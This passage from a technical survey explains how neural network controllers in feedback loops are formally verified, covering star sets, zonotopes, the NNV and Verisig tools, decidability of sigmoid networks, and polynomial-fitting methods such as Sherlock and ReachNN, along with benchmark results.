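
β ≥ 0, β ≥ z, β ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

They describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of ReLU over [l, u], so no convex enclosure of a single neuron can be tighter. In the example, the upper side is β ≤ 2(z + 1)/3, or β ≤ 1 + α in terms of the star's coefficient, and the triangle has area 1. For every neuron, the triangle's area is −ul/2, half the zonotope band's area of −ul.

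A third option, used by the neural network verifier DeepPoly, keeps the upper side of the triangle but only one of the two lower sides. This limits the number of inequalities but makes the region larger.

| Enclosure of ReLU on [−1, 2] | Area | Output range |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotope band | 2 | [−2/3, 2] |
| Upper side and y ≥ 0 | 3 | [0, 2] |
| Upper side and y ≥ z | 1.5 | [−1, 2] |
| Triangle | 1 | [0, 2] |
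| Exact (two stars) | 0 | [0, 2] |

In the two-neuron controller, the triangles bound the next state to [−0.5, 0.5], which is its exact range, but they overapproximate the controller itself. At x = 0, they allow each neuron to output anything from 0 to 0.5, so κ(0) can be anywhere in [−0.5, 0.5], although its true value is 0. This error arises because the algorithm relaxes each neuron separately and ignores that both depend on the same x.

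Bounds take more computation for a star than for a zonotope, whose bounds are sums of absolute values. The smallest value of z over a star is the minimum of a linear function subject to Cα ≤ d, so finding it requires a linear program, and finding the largest value requires another. For the cruise-control network with its 100 neurons, a single pass of one star takes up to 200 linear programs, and 50 control periods take up to 10,000. The linear programs also get larger from layer to layer, because every undecided neuron adds a variable and three inequalities.

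Tools can skip many of these programs. In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) first estimate each neuron's range from the ranges of the individual coefficients, which requires no optimization. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) describes the same approach for image networks, where the tool computes the exact range only if the estimate leaves a split possible.

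### How much the tighter enclosure proves

In 2020, Tran and colleagues, who developed star sets, tested them on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that issue collision-avoidance advice for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 hidden neurons. The tests covered a single pass through each network, with no plant, and checked two safety properties using four processor cores. For each property, 42 of the networks are safe and three are not.

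| Method | Property 3: proved safe | Total time (s) | Property 4: proved safe | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| DeepPoly's relaxation | 19 | 72 | 0 | 7 |
| Approximate star | 29 | 52 | 32 | 19 |
| Exact star | 42 | 1,371 | 42 | 470 |
| ReluVal | 42 | 416 | 42 | 27 |
| Reluplex | 42 | 28,454 | 42 | 11,880 |

Halving the area per neuron made a large difference once the errors had passed through several layers. The triangle proved 29 networks safe, compared with two for the band. The exact star algorithm settled every case and was about 21 times as fast on property 3, and 25 times as fast on property 4, as Reluplex, a solver that searches through combinations of neuron states. ReluVal, another complete method, combines interval bounds with splitting of the input set and was faster still. It gave the same answers in a third of the exact star algorithm's time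 on property 3 and in less than a tenth on property 4.

The exact algorithm never came close to the worst case of 2³⁰⁰ stars. On property 3, it produced between 88 and 70,631 stars per network and took between 1.8 and 399 seconds. All 45 networks have the same size, so this variation makes the running time hard to predict.

### Constrained zonotopes

Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, use a form between the two. A constrained zonotope keeps the zonotope's limits on the factors and adds linear equations between them:

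Z = {c + Gξ : −1 ≤ ξⱼ ≤ 1 for every j, and Aξ = b},

where the columns of G are the generators. With no equations it is an ordinary zonotope. With enough of them it can take the shape of any bounded polyhedron, so it can represent the same sets as a star. Affine maps, Minkowski sums and intersections are all exact, and so is cutting with a half-space, which adds one generator and one equation.

Both star algorithms carry over to constrained zonotopes. The tool has to write the triangle's three inequalities as equations, so each undecided neuron adds four factors and three equations, compared with one coefficient and three inequalities for a star. But when the description becomes too long, users can apply existing order-reduction methods for constrained zonotopes. Checking whether a constrained zonotope is empty or touches an unsafe set still requires linear programming.

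Splitting the reachable set increases the number of these checks in a control loop. With the approximate algorithm, Zhang and Xu solve one linear program per unsafe set in each control period. The exact algorithm requires one per unsafe set for every piece of the reachable set, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Hybrid zonotopes, which also allow factors that take only −1 or 1, can store all the pieces as one set.

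### Closing the loop in NNV

Tran's group implemented star sets in NNV (Neural Network Verification), a MATLAB tool that handles linear and nonlinear plants very differently.

For a linear plant in discrete time, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bκ(x(k)), NNV can use stars throughout the loop. *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) starts with a star of states with center c and basis matrix V. The exact algorithm turns this star into several stars of control inputs. If one of them has center c′, basis matrix V′ and inequalities P′, the corresponding star of next states has center Ac + Bc′, basis matrix AV + BV′ and inequalities P′.

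This step is exact because states and control inputs share their coefficients. P′ contains the inequalities of the original state set and every cut made in the network, so it selects exactly the states that produce the control inputs in this star. The formula then combines each state with its own input. In the running example, the star for x ≥ 0 has x = α and κ(x) = −α, so the next state is α − 0.5α = 0.5α. The star for x < 0 gives the same expression, and together the two stars cover exactly [−0.5, 0.5].

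Zhang and Xu prove the same result for constrained zonotopes. They also mention the obvious alternative of computing the sets for Ax and Bκ(x) separately and taking their Minkowski sum. In the running example, this gives ±1.5, as intervals did.

The exact loop becomes slow because each period can split every star again, so NNV also offers a faster mode. This mode still pairs each state with its own control input within the period, but encloses all the stars in a single box at the end. The box discards the dependencies between state variables and brings back the wrapping effect, though only once per period.

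Tran, Cai and colleagues tested the method on an emergency-braking system with a controller they trained by reinforcement learning. They fitted the linear plant model to CARLA, a driving simulator. The specification required the time to collision to stay above a threshold. They used star sets to determine the full range of starting conditions for which the system is safe. The older polyhedron method, which does not link control inputs to states, could not prove safety because its error grew too quickly.

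For a nonlinear plant, NNV computes the control inputs with stars and passes them to CORA, which encloses the plant's motion with zonotopes. Tran and colleagues' 2020 cruise-control tests covered both a linear and a nonlinear plant. The lead car braked harder than in the competition's version (a command of −5 instead of −2), and the gap started only 6 to 10 meters above the required minimum. They split the lead car's initial speed, from 24 to 30 m/s, into six intervals of 1 m/s. Using the box mode on the linear plant, NNV verified the three intervals above 27 m/s in less than 10 seconds each and found violations in the other three. On the nonlinear plant, which adds a small drag term, it found violations in all six, taking 278 to 372 seconds for each.

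Tran and colleagues attribute the violations to the controller's training, which used the linear model. But the drag shifts a car by only about half a meter in five seconds and acts on both cars. With the linear model, the controller had handled a lead car 2 m/s slower, so drag alone seems unlikely to explain the failures at the highest speeds.

### Does NNV lose the dependency?

Range methods are criticized for losing the link between state and control input, and Huang and colleagues make the same criticism of NNV. They tested NNV against their own tool, POLAR, on two demanding systems. On an attitude-control problem with six state variables and three control inputs, NNV split the state space extensively and ran out of memory after 25 control periods, while POLAR completed all 30 in 201 seconds. On a quadrotor with 12 states, NNV ran out of memory in the first period, while POLAR completed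 50 periods in 1,271 seconds.

These two failures are weaker evidence for the objection than they appear. Both controllers use sigmoid neurons, to which neither the exact algorithm nor the triangle applies. The quadrotor failure also came too early for errors to have built up over many periods, which suggests that the problem was the amount of computation. The stronger evidence is that Huang and colleagues could not verify any of their other benchmarks with NNV, several of which have ReLU controllers. They suggest this is likely because NNV was designed for linear systems.

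The objection is wrong for linear plants in discrete time, because the shared coefficients record which state produces which control input. In the exact mode, they still refer to the initial state after any number of control periods. The growing number of stars limits the method in this setting.

NNV's competition results on nonlinear plants support the objection. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau et al., 2019) gives NNV results for two of five benchmarks. Two of the other three results are missing for unrelated reasons, because one controller switched between two fixed forces and another had two outputs, which that version of NNV did not support. On the last of the three, a three-variable system with a cubic term, CORA kept splitting the set until it ran out of memory, which the report attributes to growing over-approximation error. Sherlock, which encloses the controller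 with a polynomial in the state, verified the same system in 41 seconds.

### Later versions

Most of NNV's development since 2020 has been for networks outside control loops. Version 2.0, released in 2023, added recurrent networks, image segmentation and neural differential equations, as well as plants that switch between modes. The newest version, described in *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), extends stars to video and to networks that operate on graphs, but adds no new type of plant. NNV entered the 2025 competition, and *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) still describes a combination of stars and CORA for nonlinear plants. NNV was not among the four entrants in 2026.

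Version 2.0 also introduced relaxed stars, which skip some of the linear programs and use the rough estimates instead. In Tumlin and colleagues' tests on 20 instances of ACAS Xu property 3, the approximate algorithm proved 10 safe in an average of 0.69 seconds. A variant that skips half of the linear programs took 0.30 seconds but proved only one safe. The exact algorithm proved eight safe and exceeded the 15-minute limit on nine, although in 2020 it had finished on all 45 networks.

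NNV3 adds ModelStar, which lets a network's weights vary within intervals. This could be useful for controllers, for example to cover the rounding when engineers compress a network for a small onboard computer. In a test on handwritten digits, Tumlin and colleagues varied one layer's weights by up to 0.2% of their range. ModelStar proved that 69 of 100 images kept their correct classification, while an earlier method proved this for 13. ModelStar does not yet model the fixed-point arithmetic that such computers often use.

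NNV3 also has a probabilistic mode for networks that are too large for the star algorithms. It runs the network on thousands of sampled inputs and uses conformal inference, a statistical method, to construct a set that contains most outputs. In the reported tests, the set was guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, to contain the output of an input drawn from the same distribution with a probability of at least 99.9%. Tumlin and colleagues emphasize that the set is not an over-approximation. It may omit some outputs, so a specification that passes in this mode is not verified in the same sense as with the other methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) also lists the mode's guarantees as only probabilistic.

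## Sigmoid and tanh controllers rewritten as hybrid systems

Exact splitting and the triangle both rely on ReLU consisting of two straight pieces. Sigmoid and tanh are curved, so networks built from them need a different treatment. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) replaces the network with differential equations that produce the same output, joins them to the plant's equations, and gives the combined system to Flow*, the Taylor-model solver from the section on plants.

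### Hybrid systems

A hybrid system mixes continuous motion with sudden jumps. It has a finite set of modes and a finite number of continuous variables, and its description has four further parts:

- Differential equations govern the variables in each mode.
- An invariant is a condition that holds for as long as the system stays in a mode.
- A guard is a condition on the variables that permits a jump to another mode.
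- A reset assigns new values to the variables during the jump.

A bouncing ball can be modeled with only one mode. Its height h and velocity v follow ḣ = v and v̇ = −9.81, with the invariant h ≥ 0. The guard is h = 0 with v < 0. If the ball keeps 80% of its speed at each bounce, the reset replaces v with −0.8v.

To analyze a hybrid system, a tool computes a flowpipe in the current mode, intersects it with the guards, applies the resets and continues from there. If the flowpipe meets two guards, the tool has to follow both branches.

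### A differential equation for one neuron

The derivative of the sigmoid is a simple expression in the sigmoid itself: σ′ = σ(1 − σ). Let z be a neuron's input and define g(t) = σ(tz). By the chain rule,

ġ = z g(1 − g), with g(0) = 1/2 and g(1) = σ(z).

A solver that starts at 1/2 and follows this equation over one unit of t therefore arrives at the neuron's output. The variable t is unrelated to physical time. The equation contains only products and no exponential, so it suits a solver that works with polynomials.

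The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², so the function g(t) = tanh(tz) satisfies ġ = z(1 − g²), with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = tanh(z).

When z ranges over a set, the solver treats it as another variable with ż = 0, like the held control input in the plant analysis. Applying the Picard operator to the constant 1/2 gives 1/2 + zt/4, and applying it again gives 1/2 + zt/4 − z³t³/48. At t = 1, this last expression is a polynomial in z that approximates σ(z), so the solver encloses the neuron's output as a function of z, not only its range.

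### The encoding of a whole network

Each hidden layer becomes one mode, in which all its neurons evolve simultaneously. Each neuron has two variables, its input z and its evolving output g. For a network with L − 1 hidden layers and a linear output layer, the modes are as follows, where z, g and b are vectors and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication.

| Mode | Motion | Guard | Reset on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
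| q₀ (g holds the network's input) | None | t = 0, so it ends at once | z := W₁g + b₁, g := 1/2 |
| qᵢ (hidden layer i) | ġ = z ⊙ g ⊙ (1 − g), ż = 0, ṫ = 1 | t = 1 | z := Wᵢ₊₁g + bᵢ₊₁, g := 1/2, t := 0 |
| q_(L−1) (last hidden layer) | Same as qᵢ | t = 1 | u := W_L g + b_L |
| q_L (output) | None | None | None |

Each reset uses the values from just before the jump. With N neurons per hidden layer, the system has L + 1 modes and 2N variables, plus t and u. Ivanov and colleagues prove by induction over the layers that the reachable values of u in the last mode are exactly the network's outputs. The encoding adds no error, so all overapproximation comes from the solver.

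In the closed-loop system, the plant's variables stay constant while the system passes through the network's modes. The plant then runs for one control period with the new u, and the system returns to q₀ with the new measurements. The resets are weighted sums, which Taylor models can propagate without losing dependency, so the control input can remain an expression in the state.

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the encoding with a network that has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

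u = 3σ(0.3x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.1) + 5σ(0.1x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.2), with x₁ in [2, 3] and x₂ in [1, 2].

The first reset sets z₁ = 0.3x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.1, which lies in [0.9, 1.4], and z₂ = 0.1x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.2, which lies in [0.9, 1.5]. The two outputs then rise together from 1/2.

| t | Range of g₁ | Range of g₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | [0.611, 0.668] | [0.611, 0.679] |
| 1 | [0.711, 0.802] | [0.711, 0.818] |

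The last reset computes u = 3g₁ + 5g₂. All the weights are positive and the sigmoid is increasing, so u is smallest at (2, 1) and largest at (3, 2). Its true range is about [5.69, 6.49].

The Picard polynomial above gives an enclosure in a single step. The error for each neuron lies between 0 and the next term of the series, z⁵/480, which leads to

u ∈ 4.325 + 0.35x₁ + 0.775x₂ − (3z₁³ + 5z₂³)/48 + [0, 0.113].

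This expression ranges over about [5.67, 6.52], slightly more than the true range, and it still contains x₁ and x₂. Flow* would take shorter steps and check a remainder for each one.

### Is the question decidable?

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the correct yes-or-no answer. The undecidability result in the first section concerns a loop that runs for an unlimited number of periods. For a single pass through a sigmoid network, decidability depends on an old problem in logic.

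Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons and quantifiers ("for all", "there exists"). He asked whether this remains true when the statements may also contain the exponential function. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that it does if Schanuel's conjecture holds for real numbers (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026, *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*). Sigmoids are built from exponentials, so Ivanov and colleagues could write the reachability question for a sigmoid network with rational weights as a statement of this kind. Reachability is therefore decidable for these networks at any depth if the conjecture is true.

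Schanuel's conjecture concerns n numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that a combination of them with rational coefficients equals zero only if every coefficient is zero. It states that among these numbers and their exponentials, at least n are algebraically independent, meaning that they satisfy no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients. Applied to 1 and e, the conjecture implies that e and e^e are algebraically independent.

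The conjecture matters because numerical evaluation can show that an expression is nonzero but can never confirm that it is zero. If the conjecture holds, exponential expressions equal zero only for algebraic reasons, which an algorithm can find. Berarducci and Gallinaro's new proof of the decidability result still assumes the conjecture. *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (D'Aquino and Eterović, 2026) also treats it as unproved.

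For networks with one hidden layer, Ivanov and colleagues prove decidability without the conjecture. Their proof removes the exponentials by a change of variables. In the small network above, setting y₁ = e^(−x₁/10) and y₂ = e^(−x₂/10) turns the first neuron into

1/(1 + e^(−0.1) y₁³y₂²),

which contains only powers and a constant. If the constant is rational, Tarski's original algorithm applies. This doesn't work for a second hidden layer, whose exponentials contain the sigmoids of the first.

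The theorem requires the weights to be rational, and e^b to be rational for every bias b. It also requires e^(x/d) to be rational for every input bound x, where d is a common denominator of the weights. Ivanov and colleagues call the assumption on parameters mild because suitable values exist arbitrarily close to any given ones. The theorem therefore covers networks with nearly the same parameters as a practical network, but it does not cover a practical network with nonzero biases, because computers store biases as rational numbers and e^b is irrational for every rational b except 0.

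Conversely, *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proved that an algorithm that verified all networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a fourth activation function, ln(1 + ReLU(z)), would also solve Tarski's exponential problem. The proof needs the fourth function, which is uncommon in practice, so it leaves open whether networks with only sigmoid and tanh are equally hard to verify.

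δ-decidability gives a weaker guarantee for networks of any depth. The user chooses a small tolerance δ > 0, and the algorithm reports either that the unsafe set is unreachable or that it is reachable once every constraint is relaxed by δ. Only the first answer settles the original question. Suppose outputs of 6.5 or more are unsafe in the small network. The true maximum is 6.494, so the network is safe, but with δ = 0.01 the relaxed unsafe set starts at 6.49 and the algorithm may return the second answer. With a small enough δ, it returns the first.

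Bounded-time reachability is δ-decidable for hybrid systems whose equations use functions, such as the sigmoid, that a computer can approximate to any desired precision. The tool dReach provides this guarantee, but Ivanov and colleagues chose Flow*, which does not, because it could handle a few hundred variables.

### Mountain Car and the quadrotor

Verisig's first test was Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning task. An underpowered car in a valley has to back up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb the other. At each time step, the car's position p changes by its current velocity v, and v changes by 0.0015u − 0.0025 cos(3p), where u is the controller's output.

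The car starts at rest with p between −0.6 and −0.4. It receives a reward of 100 at the goal and loses 0.1u² at each step, where u lies between −1 and 1. By convention, a controller solves the task if its reward averages at least 90 over 100 trials. Ivanov and colleagues instead required a reward of at least 90 from every starting position. Their controller had two layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output.

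They split the starting positions into 13 intervals because the controller acts very differently at the two ends of the range. Verisig proved the property for 12 of them, taking between 465 and 1,424 seconds for each and about three hours in total. For ten intervals, it also proved that the car arrives within 100 steps, which is enough to guarantee the reward because 100 steps can reduce it by at most 10 points. The other two intervals had bounds of 109 and 112 steps, so their proofs also depended on how much force the controller applies.

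The proof failed for the last interval, [−0.6, −0.59]. Ivanov and colleagues then found that a car starting at −0.6 earns a reward of only 88. They suggest that training included few starts from this area and that the failed proof shows where to add more.

In the second test, a quadrotor had to follow a moving reference point past obstacles. The model's six variables are the quadrotor's position and velocity relative to that point. The controller is a network with two layers of 20 tanh neurons that imitates a model predictive controller, which plans ahead by repeated optimization. The network chooses among eight actions, combining two settings each for pitch, roll and thrust. The quadrotor starts within 5 cm of the reference point in each horizontal direction and must stay within 32 cm of it along every axis. Verisig proved this for all 16 cells of the initial set, taking 647 to 3,534 seconds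 per cell and seven and a half hours in total.

Most of the difficulty came from the choice among actions. If more than one action is possible for the states in the current enclosure, the tool has to follow each of them, and the number of branches can grow exponentially over the 30 steps. The same thing happened in the 2019 competition, on a cart-pole system whose controller pushes either left or right with full force. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that Verisig proved safety for only half a second, and only for a hundredth of the specified initial set. The Verisig team divided that hundredth into 100 pieces, which took 947 seconds each on average. At that rate, the full initial set would take about 110 days.

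### Scaling with depth

Ivanov and colleagues also measured how long Verisig takes to bound the output of a network without a plant. They trained Mountain Car controllers with two to ten layers and 16 to 128 neurons per layer. For comparison, they approximated each sigmoid with about 100 line segments and gave the result to Gurobi, a solver for mixed-integer programs (optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers).

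Gurobi was faster on small networks and on large ones with few layers. Its time grew exponentially with depth, while Verisig's grew linearly because each additional layer adds only one mode. But the setup of the comparison favors Verisig on deep networks. The mixed-integer program has one binary variable for every linear piece, so ten layers of 128 neurons need about 128,000. Ivanov and colleagues chose that many pieces to match Verisig's precision, but fewer could be enough for a proof that doesn't need such a tight bound. Gurobi's times were also erratic, and it solved one nine-layer network much faster than the corresponding eight-layer one.

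### Why tools abandoned the encoding

The encoding takes a lot of computation because a general-purpose solver has to integrate differential equations whose solution is already known. In Mountain Car, the controller has three nonlinear layers, so a run of 112 steps requires 336 integrations, each over one unit of artificial time.

Neurons with large inputs also force the solver to take short steps. The Taylor series of σ(tz) around t = 0 converges only for |t| < π/|z|. If z = 10, the first step must be shorter than 0.32, and the other neurons in the layer share that step.

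The number of variables grows with the width of the network, even if the plant is small. The quadrotor's controller has 20 neurons per layer and therefore 40 variables. With t included, a polynomial of order 4 can have up to 148,995 terms. Most of these terms never arise within a layer, because each g depends only on its own z. Even so, approximating σ(z) directly at order 4 is simpler, since it needs at most five terms per neuron and no integration. Ivanov and colleagues recognized that Flow* did not exploit the special form of the sigmoid equations and expected a specialized solver to be faster and more precise.

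ReLU has a kink at z = 0, so no smooth equation of this kind describes it, and adding a guard there for every neuron would bring back the branching of the exact star algorithm. For the 2019 competition, the Verisig team therefore retrained the controllers with tanh neurons, so Verisig and the other tools analyzed different networks. In the cruise control benchmark, Verisig proved safety for 1/640 of the initial set, with a controller that had three hidden layers instead of five. The team expected that the rest of the set could be proved safe in the same way. It had no results for three of the five benchmarks.

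Verisig 2.0 (2021) computed Taylor models directly for each activation function instead of using integration. *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2021) attributes Verisig 2.0's tight enclosures on the TORA cart with a sigmoid controller to its preconditioning and treatment of remainders. NNV returned "unknown" on the same problem. Verisig still accepted only smooth activation functions and could attempt just two of the seven benchmarks.

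*Discovering Polynomial and Quadratic Structure in Nonlinear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) later used the sigmoid equation in modeling. It converts a system ẋ = σ(ax + b), whose dynamics are themselves a one-neuron network fitted to data, into two quadratic equations. One such pair, with w = σ(ax + b) and v = w², is ẇ = a(v − wv) and v̇ = 2a(wv − v²). The derivatives are with respect to physical time, so the conversion adds no artificial integration.

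Ivanov's group has also returned to treating a controller's computation as a dynamical system. In *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026) study controllers that choose the input in each control period by running a few steps of gradient descent. They treat each gradient step as a transition of a digital system embedded in the physical one and propagate Taylor models through both. These transitions are discrete, so the controller part needs no differential equation solver, but the gradient expressions can be very large. For a cart-pole controller that plans six steps ahead, the numerator of a single gradient component has 31,158 terms.

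## Fitting one polynomial to the whole controller

Verisig's encoding follows the controller's computation through every layer. But a controller with hundreds of neurons often has only a few inputs, and over the small set of states the system can occupy at one moment, its output may be close to a simple function of those inputs. The end-to-end approach therefore fits a single polynomial p to the network in each control period, over a box containing the current states, and bounds the error with an interval. Together, the polynomial and interval form a Taylor model, which a plant solver such as Flow* can use directly as the control input without processing the network's layers.

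### What the polynomial preserves

Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, give a fitted polynomial for the TORA cart. Their controller has 300 neurons in three hidden layers. With x₁ in [0.6, 0.7], x₂ in [−0.7, −0.6], x₃ in [−0.4, −0.3] and x₄ in [0.5, 0.6], the fit is

u ≈ 0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄,

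plus quadratic terms that vary by less than 0.001 over the box. The error is at most 0.0178. The linear terms vary by 0.434, so the error interval, which is 0.036 wide, is only about a twelfth as wide as the range of the polynomial. The polynomial links the rest of the variation to particular states.

The polynomial gives tighter bounds after one control period. The arm's angular velocity obeys ẋ₄ = u, and the controller updates u once per unit of time, so x₄ becomes x₄ + u after one period (ignoring a small disturbance). Substituting the polynomial for u changes the coefficient of x₄ from −2.1 to −1.1, and the new velocity lies in an interval about 0.37 wide. An analysis that uses only the range of u has to add the widths of x₄ and u, which gives an interval at least 0.50 wide even if the range is exact. It also loses the link between the new velocity and the other state variables.

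The losses build up quickly. Starting from a smaller initial box with sides of 0.01, Dutta and colleagues combined Flow* with exact-range analysis of the network and had to stop after two control periods because the enclosure had grown too large. When they used polynomials instead, they completed all 20 periods.

### Regression and a guaranteed error

Dutta's group implemented the method on top of Sherlock, a tool that finds the output range of ReLU networks. The implementation samples states from the box, runs the network on them and fits the polynomial by least squares. It starts with a linear function and adds quadratic terms to fit the remaining error. A penalty keeps the coefficients small, because large ones make the error analysis slower.

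Regression guarantees nothing about the states between the samples. Sherlock therefore needs the largest and smallest values of κ(x) − p(x) over the whole box. A ReLU network can be written as linear constraints with a binary variable for each undecided neuron, but the polynomial would make the optimization problem nonlinear, and solvers could not handle such problems even for tiny networks. Sherlock avoids this by replacing p with a piecewise linear function f:

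1. Choose a point in the part of the box not yet covered, and take the tangent plane of p at that point.
2. Grow a smaller box around the point, one side at a time, for as long as p and the plane provably differ by at most a tolerance ε.
3. Remove the smaller box from the uncovered part and repeat until nothing is left.

A mixed-integer linear program then bounds κ − f from above and below. Widening these bounds by ε on each side gives a valid error interval for p.

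For a single ReLU on [−1, 1], the least-squares quadratic p is about 0.094 + 0.5x + 0.469x². ReLU minus p ranges from −0.094 at the kink to 0.040 at x = ±0.53. Each tangent line to p stays within ε = 0.01 of it for 0.146 on either side of the point of tangency, so seven pieces cover the interval. Replacing p with the resulting piecewise linear function f widens the final error interval by at most 0.02 at each end.

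The number of pieces could become very large in higher dimensions. Sherlock limits it by splitting p into a sum of polynomials that each involve only two or three variables, and linearizing them separately. On ten benchmark systems with two to four state variables, it used at most 156 pieces in a control period. Nine of the systems took between 6 and 58 seconds. The tenth, a car model, took 1,081 seconds, and Flow* accounted for 98% of that time. Combining Flow* with output ranges did not work on any of the ten systems.

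The error analysis can still take up most of the running time. It took 93% of the total for a controller with 500 neurons in two layers, and the worst-case time of a mixed-integer program grows exponentially with the number of binary variables. The implementation also handles only ReLU, although Dutta and colleagues note that other activation functions could be approximated by linear pieces. Large initial sets are difficult because they require either a higher-degree polynomial or a wider error interval. Plants whose trajectories spread apart before they converge are also difficult, as happened with a quadrotor. Splitting the initial set helps in both cases but takes much longer when there are many state variables.

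### Bernstein polynomials

*ReachNN* removes the restriction on activation functions. It needs only the network's output at chosen points and a limit on how fast that output can change, so one controller can mix ReLU and tanh neurons.

Suppose the states lie in the box [a₁, b₁] × … × [aₘ, bₘ]. The user chooses a degree dⱼ for each variable, and tⱼ = (xⱼ − aⱼ)/(bⱼ − aⱼ) rescales that variable to run from 0 to 1. The Bernstein polynomial of κ is

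B(x) = Σₖ κ(νₖ) · ∏ⱼ C(dⱼ, kⱼ) tⱼ^(kⱼ) (1 − tⱼ)^(dⱼ − kⱼ),

where the sum runs over all combinations k = (k₁, …, kₘ) with 0 ≤ kⱼ ≤ dⱼ, and C(dⱼ, kⱼ) is the binomial coefficient. The node νₖ has coordinates aⱼ + (kⱼ/dⱼ)(bⱼ − aⱼ), so the nodes form an evenly spaced grid that includes the corners of the box. The products are never negative and add up to 1. B(x) is therefore a weighted average of the network's outputs at the nodes, with the most weight on nodes near x.

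For ReLU on [−1, 1], with t = (1 + x)/2, the first four orders are:

| Order | ReLU at the nodes | Polynomial | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | t | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | t² | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/3, 1 | t² | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1/2, 1 | 2t³ − t⁴ | 0.1875 |

*BERN-NN* (Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues, 2022) shows that the Bernstein polynomial of ReLU never falls below ReLU and that the gap is largest at the kink. The largest error is therefore the polynomial's value at x = 0. Raising the order from 2 to 3 does not reduce this error, because the degree-3 terms cancel.

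The error shrinks slowly. At high order n it is about 0.4/√n, so it is still 0.04 at order 100, and halving it takes four times the order. The least-squares quadratic above also has a narrower error interval than the Bernstein polynomial of order 2, 0.13 wide instead of 0.25. But Bernstein polynomials need no derivatives, and their error is easy to bound.

### Why a finite grid gives a guarantee

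The bound relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that |κ(x) − κ(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the box. *ReachNN* computes L by multiplying the norms of all the layers' weight matrices and the steepest slopes of their activation functions (1 for ReLU and tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid). The product is a valid Lipschitz constant but is often larger than necessary. For the two-neuron controller ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) from the earlier sections, both weight matrices have norm √2, so the computed constant is 2, although 1 would suffice.

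The Lipschitz constant L is enough to bound the error. For one input with a range of width w, the Bernstein polynomial of order n differs from κ by at most Lw/(2√n). For ReLU on [−1, 1] at order 2, the bound is 0.71, nearly three times the actual maximum error of 0.25.

Sampling gives a tighter bound. With one input, the tool divides the range into cells of width s and measures the difference between κ and B at the center of each cell. No state is farther than s/2 from a center. Over that distance, κ can change by at most Ls/2. The same limit holds for B, because its slope is a weighted average of the slopes of κ between neighboring nodes. The difference between them can therefore exceed the measured values by at most Ls:

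largest error ≤ largest measured error + Ls.

For ReLU at order 2, with L = 1, this gives:

| Cells | Largest measured error | Ls | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.226 | 0.1 | 0.326 |
| 200 | 0.248 | 0.01 | 0.258 |
| 2,000 | 0.250 | 0.001 | 0.251 |

The measured error alone is always slightly too small because no center falls exactly on the kink. The term Ls covers the error that the samples miss. The principle is the same with several inputs, but the tool must also account for the distance from a cell's center to its corners and for how fast B changes in each direction.

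### Graphics processors and retraining

The measurements at different points are independent and use the same instructions, so they suit a graphics processor. ReachNN*, a later version of the tool, evaluates the network and the polynomial on one and was 7 to 422 times as fast as the original across its benchmarks. The 422-fold speedup came from a run that returned "No" after seven control periods. Among the published runs that verified the property, the largest speedup cut the time from 3,184 seconds to 26.

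The tool can also retrain the controller through knowledge distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the original one while the training keeps its Lipschitz constant small. This reduces Ls for the same grid, and the smoother function is easier to fit with a polynomial. In one test, a system with two state variables had to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle. The analysis of the original controller took 12,718 seconds and returned "unknown". After retraining, ReachNN* verified the property in 103 seconds. Retraining took 245 seconds on average across the benchmarks.

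After retraining, the proof applies only to the new controller. An engineer who can still change the network may accept that if the new controller performs well enough, but retraining cannot show whether a controller already in use is safe.

### The cost of more inputs

Sherlock's error analysis gets harder mainly as the network gets more neurons. With the grid, extra neurons only make each evaluation a little slower, but every extra input multiplies the number of evaluations. Suppose L = 10, each state variable ranges over an interval of width 0.1, and Ls should be at most 0.01. The cells must then be at most 0.001 wide, so each variable needs at least 100 cells, even without the extra allowance for corners.

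| Inputs | Bernstein coefficients at order 2 | Grid points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100 |
| 2 | 9 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 81 | 100 million |
| 6 | 729 | 1 trillion |
| 12 | 531,441 | 10²⁴ |

A graphics processor that makes the sampling 100 times as fast therefore lets the tool handle one additional input in the same time. The tool also has to repeat the sampling in every control period.

ReachNN* took 1,126 and 1,410 seconds to verify two controllers on one of its published benchmarks, even with a graphics processor. None of its published benchmarks has more than four state variables.

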